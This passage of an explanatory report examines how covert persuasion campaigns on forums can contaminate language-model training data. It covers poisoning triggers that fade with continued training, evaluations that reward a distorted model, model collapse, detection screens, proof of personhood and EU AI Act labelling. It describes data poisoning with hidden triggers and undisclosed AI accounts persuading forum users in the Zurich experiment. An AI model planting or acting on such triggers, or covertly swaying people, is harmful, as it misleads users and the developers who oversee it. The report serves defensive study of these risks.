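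Continued training can also weaken what a model learned from poisoned documents. When Souly and colleagues kept training on clean text, the trigger for switching to German gradually became less reliable, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned documents. This conflicts with DFRLab's claim that "the only fix" for harmful content in a model's weights is a full retrain. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their triggers still work after realistic safety training, and they describe earlier findings on that question as inconclusive.

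A developer has to notice a shift before correcting it, which depends on the test. Suppose a model has somehow learned that true support for parking charges is 40%, and the developer tests it against the vote-weighted comments, which put support at 50.4%. On the scale that Santurkar and colleagues used for surveys, where a perfect match scores 1, the accurate model scores

1 − |0.40 − 0.504| = 0.90.

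A model that had absorbed the planted comments and answered 50.4% would score 1. If the test's only question were whether most people support the charge, it would mark the accurate model wrong and the distorted one right. A developer who used the results to choose between the two models, or to decide what to fix, would make the problem worse. Preference data containing the same fake votes could have the same effect.

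A random-sample survey would avoid this problem because the operator's accounts can't join it. But a survey of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it could easily detect the shift to 50% but could barely distinguish 43% from 40%. Pollsters also ask about national politics far more often than about parking in one city, so developers are least likely to have a reliable survey on subjects where there is little text besides what the operator planted.

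### When model output becomes new text

A planted opinion that a model has learned matters only if someone encounters it. A chatbot's answer may be more persuasive than the original forum reply because the user can't see where the view came from. Waight and colleagues call this laundering, since the model turns strategic messaging into what looks like objective information. They cite studies in which language models persuaded people, but those studies didn't test models that had picked up their views from a campaign.

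*LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of how agents might move opinion in a discussion. The researchers added 80 agents with fixed views to a group of 200 simulated participants. Over 50 rounds, opposition to capitalism ended 33 percentage points higher than without the agents, while opposition to feminism rose by half a point. In a test on abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect. The participants were also language models, with profiles based on Reddit users, and may change their minds more or less easily than people do. The study is therefore weak evidence about human opinion, and it provides little evidence about chatbots that answer questions one person at a time.

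There is much better evidence that model output becomes new web text. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) ran the text detector Binoculars on 15 pages from each of 117,069 English-language sites in Common Crawl. It classified a site as mostly machine-written only if its pages looked machine-written as a group. This method wrongly flagged 0.12% of sites from 2014, before modern language models. The share of mostly machine-written sites rose from 2.0% in late 2022 to 20.9% in the first seven months of 2026. The true figure is probably higher because Binoculars misses text from the newest models. Most of these sites have no obvious connection to persuasion campaigns, and many seem designed to make money from one-off visits.

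The worst version of the argument is a loop, in which models repeat a planted opinion and later models learn it from them. A simple calculation suggests that the loop adds little at present levels. Suppose that in each round of training, 5% of the comments about parking are planted, 20% are machine-written and repeat the previous model's estimate of support, and the other 75% come from people, 40% of whom support the charge. If *s* is one model's estimate, the next model's estimate is

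0.05 + 0.20*s* + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.35 + 0.20*s*.

The estimate rises from 40% to 43%, 43.6% and 43.7% in successive rounds, then settles at 43.75%. The loop adds less than one point to the 43% that the planted comments produce on their own. If the campaign stopped and each new dataset replaced the last, the error would shrink by four fifths every round. If machines wrote 80% of the comments on the subject, the estimate would instead settle at 55%.

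This calculation assumes that people's views don't change. If the models' answers persuaded some residents, organic support would also rise, and the error would last longer. Nobody knows how large that effect would be.

Model collapse also involves models learning from models, but it can begin by chance, without a campaign. If 5% of people hold some unusual view about parking, and each of 20 comments written by a model independently has a 5% chance of expressing it, there is a 36% chance that none of them will. In that case, a later model trained only on those comments would never learn the view.

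In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, had it generate a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Performance got worse over the generations, and the models increasingly produced text that was too predictable. When the researchers kept 10% of the original human text in every round, performance declined only slightly.

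Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when developers keep all the old data, in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). Small language models got worse when each generation's output replaced the previous data, but not when it was added to a growing collection that included the original human text. In a simple statistical model, they showed that replacement makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is 10 times as large after ten. With accumulation, the error after *n* generations is at most

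1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times the original. That is about 1.55 after ten generations and never more than 1.64. Since web archives usually keep old pages when they add new ones, accumulation is probably closer to what developers do.

However, keeping old human data does little to counter planted opinion. Old forum text may also contain campaigns, and a developer who keeps the text for its variety would keep those too. A model could preserve the full range of opinions about parking and still misrepresent how common each one is.

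### The experiment nobody has done

No known study has followed a persuasion campaign from a forum into a trained model, or from there to the model's users. Researchers have shown most of these steps only separately, with different material and models. Waight and colleagues connect more of them than anyone else. But they found state media in one open dataset, trained a different model on a selection of it, and then measured the opinions expressed in the answers of commercial models whose training data they couldn't inspect. State media is also far more plentiful and uniform than forum comments.

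Researchers could test the middle of the chain without deceiving anyone. They could add planted replies to a stored copy of a forum, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did with Telegram, and train several models that differ only in how many planted replies they read. After giving each model the same post-training, they could ask what share of residents support the charge. Telling apart a model that favours the charge in 43% of its answers from one that favours it in 40% would take about 4,200 answers from each, which would cost little to collect. Training would be the main expense, because each condition needs several runs to separate the effect of the replies from random differences between models. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models, so a large laboratory or a government institute could afford the experiment.

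## Screening discussion before it is used as data

Developers can screen forum text without waiting for that experiment. Dropping a suspicious reply from a dataset is much easier than removing its influence from a finished model, but someone has to identify the reply before training.

### Two clocks

A developer may copy a campaign's first post into a dataset before anyone discovers the campaign. In that case, the developer has to learn of the campaign and delete the post from the stored copy before training on it.

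Detection was slow in the University of Zurich experiment on r/changemyview. The accounts began posting in November 2024, the researchers told the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told the public on 26 April. A comment from November had therefore been online for 107 to 136 days when the moderators learned what it was. By 26 April, a developer who copied the forum on the first of every month would have copied the comment five times, with nothing to mark it as part of an experiment.

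The campaign became known only because the researchers disclosed it, and Novaknown points out that they did so after they had finished collecting data. An operator with something to hide might never disclose a campaign. Reddit had restricted 21 of the accounts, but without an explanation, a developer couldn't have known from the restrictions that the comments were part of the same campaign.

A company's contract determines whether later removals must also apply to data it already holds. The terms of Reddit's licences with Google and OpenAI are not public, so outsiders can't check what either company must do when Reddit removes a comment. Even if a developer had to delete the comment, a notice of its removal alone wouldn't prompt the developer to examine the account's other comments or the votes it cast. Companies that scraped the forum without a licence might not be notified.

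### Errors that a dataset builder can afford

In the earlier example of a forum with 100,000 accounts, a detector caught 450 of a campaign's 500 accounts but also flagged 1,990 genuine members, far too many for a moderator to ban. Someone building a dataset could still use the same detector, because excluding an account from the data doesn't ban it from the forum. Dropping every flagged account leaves 50 campaign accounts among 97,560, which cuts the campaign's share from 0.5% to 0.05% and removes 2% of the genuine accounts.

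People whose comments are wrongly removed from the dataset will probably never know, so they can't complain as a banned member can. These mistakes matter a lot if they fall on one kind of person, but little if they fall at random, because the remaining 98% of genuine members should then hold much the same opinions as the people removed.

Suppose that half of the 1,990 wrongly removed accounts belong to a group of 4,000 members who write in a similar way. The group loses a quarter of its accounts, while everyone else loses about 1%. If its members also think differently about parking, the dataset misrepresents the forum's opinion. Such uneven errors are realistic, since coordination detectors flagged some political groups on Telegram far more often than others, and text detectors can mistake non-native writers' text for machine-generated text.

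A dataset builder could look for this problem by comparing how much text the filter removes from different forums and from each side of an argument. Comparing groups of people is harder because the builder would need to know who belongs to each group, and many members use pseudonyms to keep that private.

### What different screens remove

Each screening method responds to a different property of a campaign, or to none at all.

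| Method | What it responds to | Main cost | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting before copying | Nothing by itself, but other detectors get more time | The data are older | Keeps campaigns that nobody finds |
| Using takedown lists | Whatever the platform's rules forbid | The platform has to share them | Repeats the platform's omissions |
| Grouping similar messages | Coordination | Comparing huge numbers of messages | Shrinks genuinely popular opinions |
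| Discounting suspect votes | Automation or common control | Only the platform can see who voted | Ignores unusual but genuine voters |
| Using only text from before 2022 | Age, as a sign of human authorship | No recent opinions | Keeps older campaigns |
| Filtering out machine text | Machine authorship | Works poorly on short posts | Drops honest people who use chatbots |
| Comparing results with surveys | A distorted result, whatever caused it | Good surveys are expensive | Mistakes an unusual membership for a campaign |

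**Waiting.** A developer would have had to wait up to 176 days to keep out every Zurich comment. A 90-day wait would have let in all the November comments before even the moderators knew about them. Six months is a tolerable delay for a debate that changes slowly, but a long one for opinions about an election. Any wait would keep a chatbot that searches live threads from getting the latest information. Waiting also doesn't help against campaigns that nobody discovers. If investigators eventually found half of all campaigns, and 60% of those within six months, developers who waited six months could exclude 30% of all campaigns.

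**Takedown lists.** Reddit removes an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day, often before anyone sees their posts, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Most are presumably ordinary spam, so a useful list would need to include the reason for each removal and the date the account started posting. When Reddit banned 944 accounts linked to Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2018, its routine moderation had already removed 145 of the 282 that had earned any karma from other users' votes. A list from before the investigation behind the ban would therefore have covered only about half of the accounts with karma. More recent lists may not exist, since Novaknown found no reported Reddit takedown of an influence operation from 2024 to early November 2026. Reddit may have found few such operations or not announced them.

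**Grouping similar messages.** Developers already delete exact copies, and they could also group messages that make the same point and limit each group's weight. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 comments about parking charges. People wrote 950, with 40% in favour, and a campaign wrote the other 50, all in favour. Measured support is 43%. If software groups the 50 planted comments and counts them as five, measured support falls to 385/955, or 40.3%, close to the 40% among people's own comments.

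But genuine supporters may use the same argument. If 100 of their comments end up in the group too, the software counts 150 comments as five, and measured support falls to 285/855, or 33%. The corrected figure is more than twice as far from the truth as the uncorrected one was. Limiting repetition does little harm when a model only needs to learn which arguments exist, but it can do a lot when the model is supposed to learn how many people hold each view. For that purpose, it would be safer to limit only the groups that show another sign of a campaign, such as accounts that keep voting for each other.

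**Discounting votes.** When 5% of the comments about parking were planted, fake votes that gave each one four times the weight of an organic comment raised measured support from 40% to 50.4%. If the platform removed 80% of the extra weight, each planted comment would count 1.6 times, and support would come out at

(0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 1.6) / (0.95 + 0.05 × 1.6) = 44.7%.

Wrongly discounting a few genuine votes would hardly affect this figure if both sides lost the same proportion. Schroeder and colleagues propose that platforms discount artificial engagement when they rank posts and share revenue. Platforms could also discount it in the scores they sell to developers. Schroeder and colleagues also note that fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money, so platforms may be reluctant to do this.

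Text from before 2022 contains almost no modern machine writing, but it is a poor record of current opinion and is far from free of persuasion campaigns. People ran the Russian accounts that Reddit banned in 2018, and a parking company could have paid people to type its replies in 2021.

**Machine-text filters** work much better on large amounts of text than on single comments. The website filter that He, Govindan and colleagues built missed about 15% of mostly machine-written sites when it judged each site by one page, and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the others. With 15 pages per site, those rates fell to 1.5% and 0.12%. The filter also needed pages of at least 200 tokens, which ruled out about two thirds of the English pages in the researchers' recent sample and would rule out most replies in the parking thread. Recognising text from the newest models would require a commercial detector that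 costs over 300 times as much to run.

The filter wrongly flagged some human-written sites, including one that hosted the Bible. The Bible appears many times in language models' training data, so its wording is very predictable to them. For the same reason, the filter could systematically remove genuine posts from a forum whose members often quote scripture.

**Surveys.** A developer can also compare the opinions in a dataset, or in a model's answers, with a survey of people the pollster has verified are real. This can reveal a distortion even when nobody can identify the accounts responsible. Detecting a small distortion takes a large survey. If true support for a position is 40% but the dataset shows 43%, a survey needs about 2,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

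A gap between a forum and a survey may also mean that the forum's members are unusual, so a change in the gap is more informative. If the forum has been 5 points more favourable than the city for years, and the gap jumps to 15 points in a month while the survey stays flat, someone should look at that month's posts.

### Proof of personhood

All of these methods are meant to find fakes after they have posted. Proof of personhood lets members show that they are human, ideally without revealing who they are. Some systems show only that a person is present, while others also show that the person doesn't already have another account, which would be more useful against sockpuppets.

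After the Zurich experiment became public, Reddit's chief executive Steve Huffman said that the site would need to know whether users were human, but never their names, as Social Media Today reported. But under the rules Reddit announced on 25 March 2026, it asks an account to prove that a person is behind it only if the account shows signs of automation. Reddit may restrict an account that fails. Huffman said such requests would be "rare", according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. The first version uses passkeys and Face ID on people's own devices. Reddit is also considering World ID, a biometric system, and will use government identity documents only where the law requires them.

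A passkey typically asks someone to touch a sensor or unlock a phone. PPC Land notes that this doesn't prove each account belongs to a different person, because Reddit can't tell whether one person has confirmed several. The parking operator could pass the test five times with one phone. Novaknown argues that the Zurich accounts would have passed too, since each had a researcher behind it. That is probably right, and Reddit wouldn't have asked those accounts for a passkey unless they had looked automated.

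A stricter system could limit each person to one account per forum while keeping their identity private. It would work roughly like this:

1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who doesn't already have a credential, for example with an identity document or a biometric scan.
2. The issuer approves a secret key on the applicant's phone but doesn't learn where they will use it.
3. When the person joins a forum, the phone combines the key with the forum's name to produce a code. It also produces a mathematical proof that the code came from an approved key, without revealing which one.
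4. The forum checks the proof and refuses a second account with the same code. Other forums receive different codes, so they can't compare their lists to track the person.

With this credential, the parking operator would have to find five people instead of opening five accounts. A dataset builder could also count each person once on a subject, however often they posted. But the credential doesn't show who wrote a post or who paid for it. A verified member can paste in a chatbot's reply, and Reddit has deliberately set no sitewide rule against AI-written text. A paid human commenter with one account would also pass every check without faking anything.

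People can also rent out their accounts. Novaknown found sellers offering new Reddit accounts for about 9 cents, accounts registered in 2022 for about 56 cents, and comments posted from old accounts for 20 cents each, or a dollar for five replies. Accounts tied to a one-per-person credential would surely cost more. If people charged $10 to post one reply from their own account, the parking operator would pay $50 for five replies, while a campaign of 50,000 replies would cost $500,000. Proof of personhood would therefore deter large campaigns much more than it would protect a local thread where five replies are enough.

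Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger identity signals among the most promising ways to make mass manipulation more expensive, but they call proof of personhood "no panacea". Millions of people online have no identity documents, biometric checks threaten privacy, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real names could endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They suggest letting verified people post anonymously, reverifying them periodically, and charging small subscription fees to discourage botnets.

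Verification can distort a dataset too. If 30% of a forum's genuine members verify themselves, and half of those support parking charges compared with about 36% of the rest, true support is about 40%. A developer who kept only verified members would measure 50%, an error about as large as the one the fake votes caused, even with no campaign. Such a difference could easily arise, because several Reddit users said they would leave if the site made identity checks compulsory, and people with the most to lose from exposure are probably the most reluctant to verify.

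Reddit also plans to use members' reports, including comments that accuse someone of being a bot, to decide which accounts look suspicious. PPC Land points out that people could abuse this by reporting members with minority views until Reddit makes them prove they are human. Members who give up at that point disappear from the forum and from any dataset copied from it later.

### The proposed AI Influence Observatory

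Campaigns often cross several sites, so a developer would ideally have one place to look up known cases. In their January 2026 article, Schroeder and colleagues propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, charities and international institutions that would agree on standards of evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Platforms would contribute limited, privacy-protecting data, which approved researchers could analyse in secure environments. Journalists, community groups and whistleblowers would supply other evidence. An impartial body could investigate serious international cases and publish its findings.

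The proposal is mainly meant to help regulators and speed up the response to campaigns, although the article also lists contaminated training data among the harms. To be useful to a dataset builder, the reports would need to include the accounts involved and when they were active, in a format that software can match against stored text. Publishing those details would expose anyone the observatory had wrongly accused. Careful verification would reduce that risk but delay detection, perhaps by months.

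One compromise would be to share unconfirmed cases privately with dataset builders, who can set text aside and restore it if the suspicion proves wrong. Regulators and the public would see only verified cases. This would suit builders, who can tolerate more mistakes, but outsiders would find it harder to check whether the private list was fair. The observatory would also rely partly on platforms' takedown lists, so it could miss campaigns that they missed.

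### Disclosure under the EU AI Act

A label that appears with a post would reduce the detection delay to zero. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires some labels of this kind. It sets separate duties for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* gives the dates from which these duties apply.

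| Duty | Who has it | Applies from | How the parking replies could escape it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are interacting with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 | The operator posts the replies by hand |
| Mark generated text so that software can recognise it | Provider | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | The mark is lost in copying, or the operator builds a private tool from an open-weight model and ignores the rule |
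| Label AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | The operator ignores the rule |

The later date for existing systems comes from amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). According to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, about 190 organisations had by 31 July signed a voluntary code that explains how companies can meet the marking and labelling duties, but operators of secret campaigns are unlikely to sign the code.

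The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets the Act, though only the EU's Court of Justice can settle its meaning. AI bots on social media fall under the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI, and agents should also disclose whom they are acting for. The duty doesn't cover a person who passes on a chatbot's text, as the parking operator did. Replies that people properly review and send themselves are also exempt, but providers can't avoid the duty just by making human review possible.

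The labelling duty fits the parking case better. It covers opinions as well as facts, and local as well as national matters. If the city were in the EU, a company that posted AI-written replies about its parking charges on a public forum would probably have to label them. The Act makes an exception when someone has reviewed the substance of the text and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. But the Commission expects whoever takes responsibility to publish their identity and contact details, which the operator couldn't do without exposing the campaign.

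Even a correct label would leave out most of what readers need to know, because the labelling duty covers how someone produced the text but not who paid for it or how many people are behind it. The operator could mark all five replies as AI-written and still pose as five residents who had each asked a chatbot for help. Other laws, such as those on misleading advertising, might forbid posing this way.

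The Act also excludes people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a resident who asks a chatbot to write a reply doesn't have to label it. A repeat of the Zurich experiment might be exempt because the Act doesn't apply to systems that researchers develop and use only for science. Research ethics rules would still apply. A developer therefore can't assume that a person wrote an unlabelled post, or that a labelled one belongs to a campaign.

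Companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies the limit is the lower of the two, so a parking firm with a turnover of €2 million could face at most €60,000. Authorities would first have to detect the campaign, with all the problems that involves.

Labels may not reach a dataset. Platforms that only host other people's posts have no labelling duty under Article 50. The Commission strongly encourages them to preserve marks and labels, but a platform could omit these when it exports a thread for sale. Nobody has to add labels to text published before 2 August 2026, so older forum archives will mostly remain unlabelled.
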